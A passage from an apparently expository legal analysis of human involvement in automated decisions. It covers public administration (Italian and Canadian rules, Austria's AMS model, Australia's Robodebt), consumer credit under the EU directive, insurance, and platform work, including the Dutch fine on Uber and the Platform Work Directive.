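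In its judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State welcomed software for large, standardised procedures without discretion. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in technical form. The ministry therefore had to weigh any interests before programming it, and teachers and courts had to be able to understand and review it. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court also allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions. It required that the person affected can learn how the algorithm works, that the algorithm does not discriminate, and that a human in the process can check the result and confirm or reject it.

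The December judgment is more permissive than section 35a in that the town could use an algorithm for Berta's hardship claim, but stricter in that a person must be able to reject the result. Italy's Law 132/2025 continues in this direction. Ferrari Zumbini notes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that, under the law, authorities are to use AI to work faster and better while keeping its operation understandable and its use traceable. The human official remains solely responsible for the decision.

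Access to a program's source code can matter as much as the legal test. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social subsidy. An organisation like Civio could use source code to find an error that affects thousands of people who never complained, although Berta could not learn from the code why the town refused her.

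### Canada's test of impact

Canada's federal directive, in force since 2019, uses a system's impact level, rather than discretion, to decide where a human must act. An authority completes a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for effects that are brief and easy to reverse, to level IV, for effects that are irreversible and perpetual. Software may make the final decision only at levels I and II.

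A 300-euro allowance would probably fall in the lower half of the directive's impact levels, so the directive would let software refuse Berta despite the word "may". Ordinary Canadian administrative law still prohibits fettering a discretion, so complying with the directive would not by itself make her refusal lawful. If the payment were somebody's only income, the town would probably need a human even to apply an exact income limit. An official who checks that 1,260 is more than 1,200 has little to judge, but she might notice that the figure includes a one-off payment.

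| Rule | Paying Anna | Refusing Berta |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Software, if a legal provision permits it | Official, because the town has discretion |
| Germany, social benefits | Software | Official, because her comment calls for individual handling |
| Finland | Software that follows written rules | Official for the hardship question; software may do the rest |
| Sweden | Software | Software, but the town must deal with her comment |
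| Austria, 2026 bill | Software, if a regulation lists the allowance | Software if the regulation covers hardship; official if she objects in time |
| France | Software that the town controls and can explain | The same, with an appeal that does not rely on the algorithm alone |
| Italy, judgment 8472 | Software, with a human able to reject the result | The same |
| Canada | Software at levels I and II | The same, subject to the rule against fettering |

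### Scores for Austrian job-seekers

All these tests become harder to apply when software only advises an official. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work and classified them as high, medium or low. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. Counsellors could change the classification. The published version of the model lowered the estimate for women, for people over 50 and for women with caring duties, because people in these groups had found work less often in the past.

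The model predicted an outcome, but the decision it supported was whom to help. A low estimate could justify spending either more or less on someone, and past employment data cannot show which is right. The AMS made that choice as a matter of policy, then used the score to apply it to each person.

In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, relying on the counsellors' power to make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a counsellor's formal power to decide did not take the system outside Article 22 if the score largely determined the group in practice, and that the lower court should have established how counsellors actually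 used the score.

Counsellors may be instructed to discuss the score with the job-seeker and correct it where necessary. This instruction would be weak evidence of human judgement if each interview lasted ten minutes and counsellors had to justify in writing any departure from the score but not agreement with it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused far more harm than any case above, and it involved hardly any discretion. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare department used it to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the summary on the page of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. Where the figures did not match, it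 often divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

The method gives the right answer only for people whose earnings are steady. Suppose a woman earned 1,600 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefit for the other 13 fortnights, in which she correctly reported no income. Her annual income was 20,800 dollars, an average of 800 a fortnight. Under an invented rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 300 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid 250 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for 3,250 dollars, although she owes nothing.

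The department averaged the woman's income instead of making a finding of fact about what she earned in each fortnight. The rest of the calculation may have been correct. The department then left it largely to recipients to disprove the result, so somebody who got a letter in 2016 might have had to find payslips from 2010. But the law required the department to have evidence of a debt before it could demand payment.

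Under the scheme, the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars of this from 381,000 people. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income in November 2019. The Federal Court declared one such debt invalid that month, after the government conceded the case.

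A settlement of 1.2 billion dollars followed in 2020. Most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, and only 112 million dollars was compensation, or about 280 dollars each for 400,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation, after the inquiry produced new evidence of what officials knew.

That inquiry, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the rules on calculating income. The New Daily reports evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Holmes recommended that the authorities investigate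 some individuals for possible offences. She also recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

People gave the bad advice and failed to act on the good advice, so the case does not show that officials are safer than software. Officials could have averaged incomes by hand, but automation let the department make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without employing anyone to look at the payslips.

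### Whether discretion is the right test

Authorities have good reasons to automate more. Ferrari Zumbini lists speed in handling large volumes and a lower risk of subjective bias. Suppose one of the town's officials accepts 60% of hardship claims and her colleague accepts 20% of very similar ones. Berta's allowance would depend on which official handles her form. A program would apply one standard to everybody, which the town could publish. Officials would also have more time for unusual cases. Automation can also help people who never apply. Austria already pays some family benefits without an application, and the 2026 bill would make it easier to do the same elsewhere.

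Equal treatment is a reason to automate only to the extent that cases are alike. A program with no field for a broken boiler treats Berta the same as someone with the same income and a working boiler. The uniform results would look fair in the town's statistics because the statistics would not show that Berta's boiler was broken. The town could make its officials' decisions more consistent in other ways, such as by writing guidelines and regularly comparing decisions.

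Critics of section 35a call it too strict because it excludes harmless cases from automation. Suppose a statute provides that a town "may" waive a 5-euro fee, and the town's guidelines waive it for every pensioner. An official who handles a pensioner's request formally has discretion but has nothing to weigh. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat such binding guidelines as a borderline case. They think automation may be lawful if the circumstances leave only one acceptable result. Bavaria's own law no longer excludes discretionary decisions from automation, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to keep offering advice and hearings in person.

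The test is also too crude, because it allows software to make decisions that need judgement. If the allowance statute said that the town "shall" pay in cases of hardship, the town would have no discretion. German courts would review the town's reading of "hardship" in full, so it would probably have no margin of assessment either. On its wording, section 35a would then permit software to refuse Berta, although somebody would still have to judge whether a broken boiler is a hardship. Some scholars want to extend the exclusion to standards like "prevailing public interest", but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the legislative history.

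A ban on automating discretion would hardly have affected the Robodebt scheme, because the department had to recover real overpayments and the size of a debt followed from the income figures. A duty to consider what recipients said about their earnings would have helped some of them, but requiring the department to have evidence of each fortnight's income before sending a demand would have protected nearly all of them.

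Ferrari Zumbini argues that the old division between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions no longer works, partly because authorities now exercise much of their discretion when they design the software. She proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid. These categories describe modern practice better, but they reflect how an authority has chosen to work and are not enough by themselves to determine whether that choice was lawful. The Finnish criterion, whether the matter needs case-by-case consideration, is more useful for determining lawfulness than the German one. Under the Finnish criterion, an official would decide Berta's hardship claim whether the statute said "may" or "shall", and could have to decide a disputed payslip as well. The criterion is also vaguer, so an authority that wants to save money will find it easier to argue that its cases need no individual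 consideration.

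## Credit and insurance decisions

Public law places few limits on how a private bank refuses loans, because the bank has no statutory discretion and nobody has a right to a loan from it. The main sector limit in the EU is Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026. It regulates how lenders assess whether a borrower can repay, and gives the borrower a right to human review even if a loan officer took part in the decision.

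The directive applies to most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains that the directive removes the old 200-euro minimum and covers many interest-free and "buy now, pay later" plans. A company that finances a 60-euro pair of shoes in three instalments may now have to check whether the buyer can afford them. Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) reports that mortgages, some loans from employers and leases without an obligation to buy remain outside the directive.

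### The seven steps of a consumer loan

| Step | What software may do | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Compare the applicant with her documents | A failed check that ends the application is a refusal and may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Income verification | Read payslips and bank transactions | The lender must verify the information, if necessary against independent documents |
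| Score | Predict the risk of default | No special-category data and no data from social networks |
| Affordability assessment | Subtract expenses and debts from income | The assessment must serve the borrower's interest and cover more than her credit history |
| Threshold | Apply the cut-off | The lender must document its procedure and may not lend if repayment is unlikely |
| Pricing | Calculate a personal interest rate | The lender must disclose that automated processing personalised the price |
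| Refusal | Send the message | The message must mention the automated processing, the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision |

The directive does not require a person to carry out any of these steps before the first decision. But Article 22 still applies, so a lender that lets software refuse people on its own needs a legal ground.

A credit score predicts whether the bank will get its money back, while an affordability assessment tests whether the borrower can pay without running short elsewhere. Somebody who has never missed a payment may already have six instalment plans. Simone Capecchi of the credit-information company Crif, quoted by Mazza (2026) in *Più verifiche sugli acquisti a rate*, says that lenders can no longer look only at the credit risk of a single transaction, because small loans add up.

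Article 18(11) contains the same point as a rule that the assessment may not rest exclusively on credit history. The wording of that rule is not limited to approvals, so a lender takes a risk if it refuses low scorers without looking at their income. The lender might argue that the rule matters only for approvals, because the duty to assess applies before it concludes a loan agreement.

Borrowers have less protection over the price of credit than over a refusal. If software personalises an offer, for example by setting the interest rate at 14% instead of 8%, the lender must tell the borrower. She can ask for a review of the creditworthiness assessment behind the offer, but Article 18 does not expressly let her contest the price.

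### Data the lender may not use

Article 18(3), in the final text published by the Council of the EU, excludes special-category data from the assessment and excludes social networks as a source. Recital 55 mentions health data, including cancer data. The article has no exception for consent.

This changes the answer for the woman whose missed payments came from an illness. Under the GDPR alone, her bank could use her letter about the illness if she explicitly consented. But a lender covered by Article 18 must leave the illness out of the assessment, even if considering it would help her. An officer can probably still consider the financial facts, for example that her income fell for four months and has since recovered. The application form should therefore ask for dates and amounts, and tell applicants not to include medical details.

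Income verification can also bring in special-category data unnoticed, because bank transactions may show trade-union dues, clinic bills or donations to a church. A lender that uses software to read transactions needs to filter these entries out before it calculates the score.

### Human intervention under Article 18

The right to human intervention in Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the loan decision.

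| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 18(8) of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision based solely on automated processing | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing |
| Required effect | Legal or similarly significant | None specified |
| Legal ground for automation | One of three | None required |
| Who owes the duties | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can include a credit agency | The lender |
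| Legal force | Applies directly | Depends on national law |

If an officer reads the whole file alongside the score, the decision is probably outside Article 22, but the applicant still has rights under Article 18. The applicant does not have to prove how strongly the officer relied on the score. Even a simple program that adds up household expenses processes personal data automatically, so few modern loan applications will fall outside Article 18.

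A lender that buys credit scores must be able to explain them, so its contract with the credit agency should require the agency to supply the information needed to do so. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court addressed lenders' lack of this information by placing duties on the agency.

Compliance with Article 18 does not provide a legal ground under Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission stated in its proposal that the credit rules would not diverge from the GDPR, and recital 56 preserves the GDPR's application. Under the same recital, a review need not end in a loan. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer, so lenders can offer a slow or superficial review unless national law or a supervisor prevents it.

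### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws. In its *January infringements package* of 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report complete transposition. Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Commission sent a second warning to 16 of them: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. They had two months to respond before the Commission could take them to court. A country's absence from the October list suggests that it has reported its law, but the Commission may not have approved the content.

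Ireland has since adopted regulations that took effect on 20 November. Austria's parliament passed its act in May, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026). The firm adds that countries may not in principle deviate from the directive, even to protect consumers better. Italy has also transposed the directive but kept exclusions for some deferred payments to traders, according to Pagamenti Digitali's *CCD2, cosa cambia per BNPL e carte di pagamento* (2026). The German government adopted a bill in September 2025, according to Meußer's *Proposed Bill Implementing Directive (EU) 2023/2225 On Credit Agreements For Consumers Adopted* (2025), and Germany was not on the October list.

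Spain's government approved a preliminary draft in January 2026 but had not given it final approval by October. Portugal had not published a bill or opened a consultation when ECO ran the opinion piece *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026), a few months before the start date. The article points out that a borrower cannot invoke a directive directly against a private lender. Portuguese courts would have to interpret the older national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Borrowers can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR directly, so a Portuguese borrower refused by software alone still has her rights under it. If an officer genuinely made the decision, she may have no right to a second review until Portugal passes its law.

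### A photographer with irregular income

Carla photographs weddings in Vienna. At the start of March she applies for a 6,000-euro loan to replace her kitchen. She would repay about 270 euros a month for 24 months, starting in March. Her score is 51 and the bank's cut-off is 50. The software then averages her income for the last three months, which was 900, 700 and 800 euros, and refuses the loan because her living expenses and existing debts come to 1,400 euros a month.

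But Carla earns 3,600 euros a month from May to September and about 800 a month for the rest of the year, a total of about 23,600 euros. The software has no information about the season.

| Monthly figures in euros | Software, last three months | Reviewer, last twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 800 | 1,967 |
| Expenses and existing debts | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Left before the new instalment | −600 | 567 |
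| Left after the new instalment | −870 | 297 |

Carla asks for a review. The officer requests her last two tax assessments, to check that the previous summer was not an exception, and her signed bookings for the coming one. The officer also has to check whether Carla can pay the instalments in months when her income is below the annual average. Carla will be 870 euros short in both March and April, but her savings of 2,500 euros cover the total of 1,740 euros. The officer can lawfully replace the income figure, repeat the assessment and approve the loan. If Carla had only 1,300 euros in savings, she could cover her living costs until May but not the first two instalments. The officer could then start repayment in May, since recital 54 calls for a repayment schedule tailored to the borrower.

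Under Article 18(6), the officer may not approve the loan out of sympathy if she still thinks Carla is unlikely to repay, so an override must be a corrected assessment. She also may not count the bookings on Carla's Instagram page, although Carla can send her the contracts. If the bank lends and later finds that the officer made a mistake, it cannot cancel the loan for that reason unless Carla knowingly withheld or falsified information.

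After several reviews like this one, the bank should change the rule to average twelve months' income for self-employed people, so that the next photographer doesn't need a review. But if the venue that supplied half of Carla's bookings closed in February, the new rule would still put her income at 1,967 euros and approve the loan, and she would have no reason to ask for a review. The form therefore also needs a question about expected changes in income, and an officer should read the answers.

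### Whether overrides make lending less consistent

Lenders argue that with manual overrides, similar applicants' results depend on who reads their files. One officer might accept Carla's bookings as evidence of income, while another insists on money already in her account. The credit industry also warned during the GDPR negotiations that compulsory human assessment would cause delay and bias.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, give this argument some support. They examine two ways of handling uncertain predictions under British law, with consumer credit as one of their examples. In the first, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the officer decides without it. In the second, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

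H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of default. The entropy H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. If a bank sets the threshold at 0.9, an applicant with a predicted default risk of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 and triggers the special treatment, while an applicant with a risk of 10% has an entropy of 0.47 and does not.

People from groups with little credit data tend to receive uncertain predictions more often. The first design therefore sends more of them to officers working without the model, where they wait longer and the outcome can depend on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination. They prefer the warning flag because it lets officers see a prediction for every applicant, but they do not claim that it improves decisions.

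The research reviewed in the paper also points to the opposite problem, automation bias, which can get worse when the model's recommendation comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Officers with this bias would rarely override the model, so their decisions would be consistent but would repeat its errors. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis without lending data, so it doesn't show how often officers override the model too freely or too little.

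Carla's case also weakens the claim that software is consistent. If she applied in October, the same program would average her income from July to September at 3,600 euros a month and approve the loan, even though her finances over the year would be the same. An entropy threshold would not reliably catch the mistake, because a model can assign high confidence to a prediction even when its input lacks an important fact.

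To measure its own overrides, a lender can have two officers read the same 100 files separately and count how often they disagree. It can also compare repayment with the model's predictions. If the model predicted 24 defaults among 200 loans that officers approved against its advice, and only 15 borrowers defaulted, the officers probably knew something useful. This comparison works only for approvals. Whatever the results, a lender covered by Article 18 must keep human review available on request, but it can give reviewers common guidelines and require them to record their reasons.

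### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal law lets a lender use software alone to refuse an applicant, without a special legal ground or later human review, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must state the main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

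If Carla lived in the United States, she might receive a notice that her income was too low for the amount she requested. The notice would be accurate, but she might not realise that the software had counted only three winter months of income. She could apply again in October, but the federal Act would not entitle her to have somebody read her tax returns. Colorado's new Act adds a right to request human review of lending decisions.

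The duty to give reasons also limits which models a lender can use, because a lender that cannot identify the actual reasons for a refusal cannot comply, however accurate its model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this to complex algorithms in a 2022 circular. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to choose a reason from the standard form if it did not reflect what had actually lowered the applicant's chances. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

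Regulation B lets creditors use age more freely in a tested scoring model than in a manual assessment. A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. An officer who assesses applications by hand may consider age only to establish something else relevant to creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will continue.

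### Insurance pricing

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list does not include pricing for motor, home or travel insurance. Once the postponed duties apply, life and health insurers will have to arrange human oversight of these systems and assess their effect on fundamental rights. Human oversight does not require an underwriter to approve every premium.

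In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk. EIOPA said insurers should assess the risk of each use and adapt their controls to it, including data quality, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. The opinion guides supervision but gives customers no new right to have a person review their premium.

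Article 22 of the GDPR may give insurance customers a right to human involvement in automated decisions that significantly affect them. A motor premium that is 20 euros higher will rarely have such an effect, but a premium so high that a courier can no longer afford the insurance he needs to work probably will. Life insurers often use health data, and when they do, they cannot rely on the contract alone to justify fully automating such a decision.

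A lender may not use a cancer diagnosis to assess creditworthiness, but an insurer may use it to price a policy that covers the loan. Article 14(4) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires insurers to stop using the diagnosis after a period set by each country, at most 15 years after treatment ends. If a country chooses ten years, an insurer may not use the diagnosis in 2026 for someone whose treatment ended in 2014. Software can apply this rule well because the insurer can remove the diagnosis before pricing, whereas an underwriter who has read it may still be influenced by it.

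### Insurance claims

Insurers base prices on a forecast about a group of similar customers, whereas a claim concerns one event under an existing contract. If the policy covers the event, the insurer owes the money, so refusing the claim has a legal effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. However, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance does not include claims handling.

Software can handle many parts of a claim, such as checking that the policy was in force, estimating a repair from photographs and subtracting the excess. Exclusions are harder to automate. Suppose a man claims 3,000 euros for a stolen electric bicycle under a policy that requires "reasonable care". He states on the claim form that the bicycle was not locked, and the software rejects the claim. He had left it for two minutes to help a neighbour who had fallen on the stairs. "Reasonable care" is an evaluative standard,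 and the form gave him no way to mention the neighbour. Refusals of health cover also raise the question of medical need.

An insurer can avoid most of this risk by paying clear claims automatically and sending every proposed refusal or reduction to a person. As with the online lender's loan refusals, this takes far less staff time than reading every file. An insurer that could work this way will struggle to show that fully automated refusals are necessary for the contract.

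A fraud flag should lead to an investigation, because it shows that a claim resembles past frauds, not that the customer lied. Many American states base their claims rules on a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The act lists refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice. An insurer that refused the bicycle claim because of one ticked box would struggle to show that it had investigated reasonably.

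## Hiring, managing and dismissing workers

A delivery app makes dozens of automated decisions about the same courier in an evening. Most matter little, and the service could not run if a person had to approve each one. Employment rules therefore become stricter the closer a decision comes to ending someone's income.

Marco delivers meals by bicycle in Milan. Software offers him orders, sets the pay for each and decides how early in the week he may book shifts. If his customer rating falls, he has to book later and gets fewer Friday evening shifts. If the software flags his account for possible fraud, the platform may block it, and he earns nothing until somebody unblocks it.

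| Decision about Marco | Article 22 of the GDPR | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Offer one order to someone else | Effect usually too small | Software may decide; explanation and review on request |
| Give him fewer shifts for months | Covered if the loss of income is significant | The same |
| Refuse to pay for a completed order | Probably covered, because he loses a legal claim | Software may usually decide, but he gets written reasons and can ask for review |
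| Restrict, suspend or close his account | Covered if the effect on his income is significant | A human must decide; written reasons and review on request |

Software can allocate shifts without human judgement, but a person may still need to decide which absences should count against a worker. In December 2020 a court in Bologna examined the ranking that Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, had used to decide which riders could book sessions first. Riders lost points if they missed a booked session without cancelling in time, whatever the reason. The court found indirect discrimination because a rider on strike lost points in the same way as one who had overslept.

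### Ranking applicants

Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. Ranking applicants can have the same effect as rejecting them, although employers often argue that their software only ranks people and a recruiter chooses. Suppose 2,000 people apply for ten jobs, and a recruiter reads the ranked applications from the top until she has enough candidates to interview. If she stops at number 100, nobody reads the other 1,900 applications. The software hasn't formally rejected those applicants, but they are excluded because of their rank and the point at which the recruiter stopped reading.

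The example fits the ICO's finding that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of their hiring. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a recruiter who carefully interviews the last 20 candidates does not count as involved in the early rejections.

British employers may still screen applicants by software alone, but they must give all 1,900 whose applications nobody read the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. They also have to watch for special-category data, since a timed online test can reveal a disability. The Equality Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable for each person.

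An employer can easily check its ranking by having a recruiter read 50 of the 1,900 applications, chosen at random. If the recruiter would have interviewed five of those people, the ranking has probably hidden about 190 suitable candidates. But an employer with only ten jobs to fill may not care, and the applicants cannot find out that they were missed. Regulators therefore have more reason than the employer to check early screening.

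### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers is the 824,990,000 euro fine on the ride-hailing company Uber, which the Dutch data-protection authority published on 21 August 2026. The case began in France, where the human-rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

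Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for two reasons: suspected fraud and low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems blocked the account permanently. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of suspected fraud, such as drivers who seemed to take detours to raise the fare or to accept trips without intending to complete them.

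The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22's prohibition on fully automated decisions. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" and says the decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money through the app while their access was blocked. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has since stopped the violations.

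Uber disputes part of this account. According to Sterling, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The last statement is compatible with the authority's findings, which in fraud cases concern only temporary blocks. The factual dispute is about permanent deactivation for low ratings. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined policies it dropped years ago, and that it now offers human reviews and appeals.

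Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and the other four years. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so the amount per deactivated driver, about 6.5 million euros, means little. A court might still consider the fine too high. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October.

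Employers should take the finding on temporary blocks seriously, even if the amount changes. A driver who pays rent from this week's fares loses money as soon as they are suspended, and a later apology does not replace it. Many companies treat suspension during an investigation as harmless, which it may be for a salaried employee on full pay.

### What the Amsterdam judges asked about the reviewers

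The Dutch authority found no human involvement. Three years earlier, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on a harder case, involving a company that did have human reviewers. Drivers, most of them from the United Kingdom, had brought claims against Uber and its competitor Ola.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that employees of a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not been able to explain their side to the employees in person.

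Ola's software calculated a fraud probability for each driver and built an earnings profile that influenced which rides he was offered. In the Ola case, the court treated these as automated decisions too, and it took a similar view of Uber's matching of drivers with passengers. The drivers therefore had a right to information about the logic behind these decisions, even though nobody had lost an account.

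The rulings gave individual drivers access to information, whereas the 2026 decision punished the company for a practice. They also differ in what an employer has to prove. An employer accused of having no reviewer can defend itself by naming one, but under the Amsterdam approach it also has to show how the reviewer worked. If the software flags a driver because his route was four kilometres longer than the shortest one, a log with only the reviewer's name and the word "confirmed" would probably fail. A useful record would show that she opened the map, checked for road closures, read the driver's reply and explained why she did or did not believe it.

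### The Platform Work Directive

The Amsterdam drivers had to argue about how much the reviewers contributed to decisions because Article 22 covers only solely automated ones. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) avoids much of that argument because it also covers systems that support decisions, if those decisions significantly affect people who work through a platform. Its rules on algorithms apply whether or not those people are employees, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by calling a worker self-employed.

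The strictest rule, Article 10(5), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the contract or account of someone who works through a platform, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The article makes no exception for short suspensions or suspected fraud. The person's consent does not remove this requirement, although under the GDPR consent can be a ground for full automation.

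The directive does not define how much a person must do to have "taken" a decision. If a click were enough, a manager who approved 200 suspensions in ten minutes would satisfy the wording. A court would more likely follow the Amsterdam judges and ask what she had looked at. The directive partly supports this reading, since it requires the people who oversee the systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing that job, which matters because a reviewer who expects to be punished for reinstating couriers will reinstate fewer of them.

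Marco can ask for an oral or written explanation of any other decision that the system took or supported, and discuss it with a trained contact person. If the platform blocks his account, refuses to pay him or changes his contractual status, it must send him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him.

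By Marco's first working day, the platform must also tell him the main parameters of its systems, their relative importance and the grounds on which it can suspend him. It must inform applicants about the systems it uses in recruitment before the procedure starts. Every two years, it must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions together with workers' representatives.

### Data that a platform may not process

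Some uses of data are forbidden even if a person makes the final decision. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives;
- collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
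- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability, health or sexual orientation;
- identify someone by comparing biometric data with a database of many people.

A platform may not analyse a worker's voice for signs of anger during a support call, or track the worker's phone after they log off. It can still ask for a photograph and compare it with the one the worker provided earlier, because this only confirms that the worker is the account holder. The bans apply from the start of recruitment.

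Under the rule on inference, the platform may not use software to infer from slower deliveries that Marco is unwell, even to spare him a low score. It has to find out another way, and the simplest is to ask couriers whether anything explains a bad week and pass their answers to a person. It should not feed the answers into the scoring model, because that would bring health data into the ranking.

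### Four states on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report based on an analysis by the news outlet EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

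A few days earlier, in late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only three countries, without Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now start infringement proceedings, which may end in fines. Countries that are late may also pass weak laws. Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk of this in Czechia.

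Marco can rely on a national law because he works in Italy. A courier in Berlin cannot invoke the directive directly against a private platform, just as a Portuguese borrower cannot invoke the new credit rules against her bank. The Berlin courier can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but must then show that the decision was solely automated.

The directive also does not cover workers outside platforms. A hotel that plans its cleaners' shifts with software is not a digital labour platform, because its guests do not order the cleaners' work through an app. For such workers, national dismissal law often requires human involvement in other ways. In Germany, for example, a dismissal is void without a signature on paper, and the employer must first hear the works council if there is one. These rules do not mention algorithms, but together they make it hard for a program to dismiss anyone without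 a person noticing. They do not apply when software gives someone months of poor shifts, which may lead that person to resign.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

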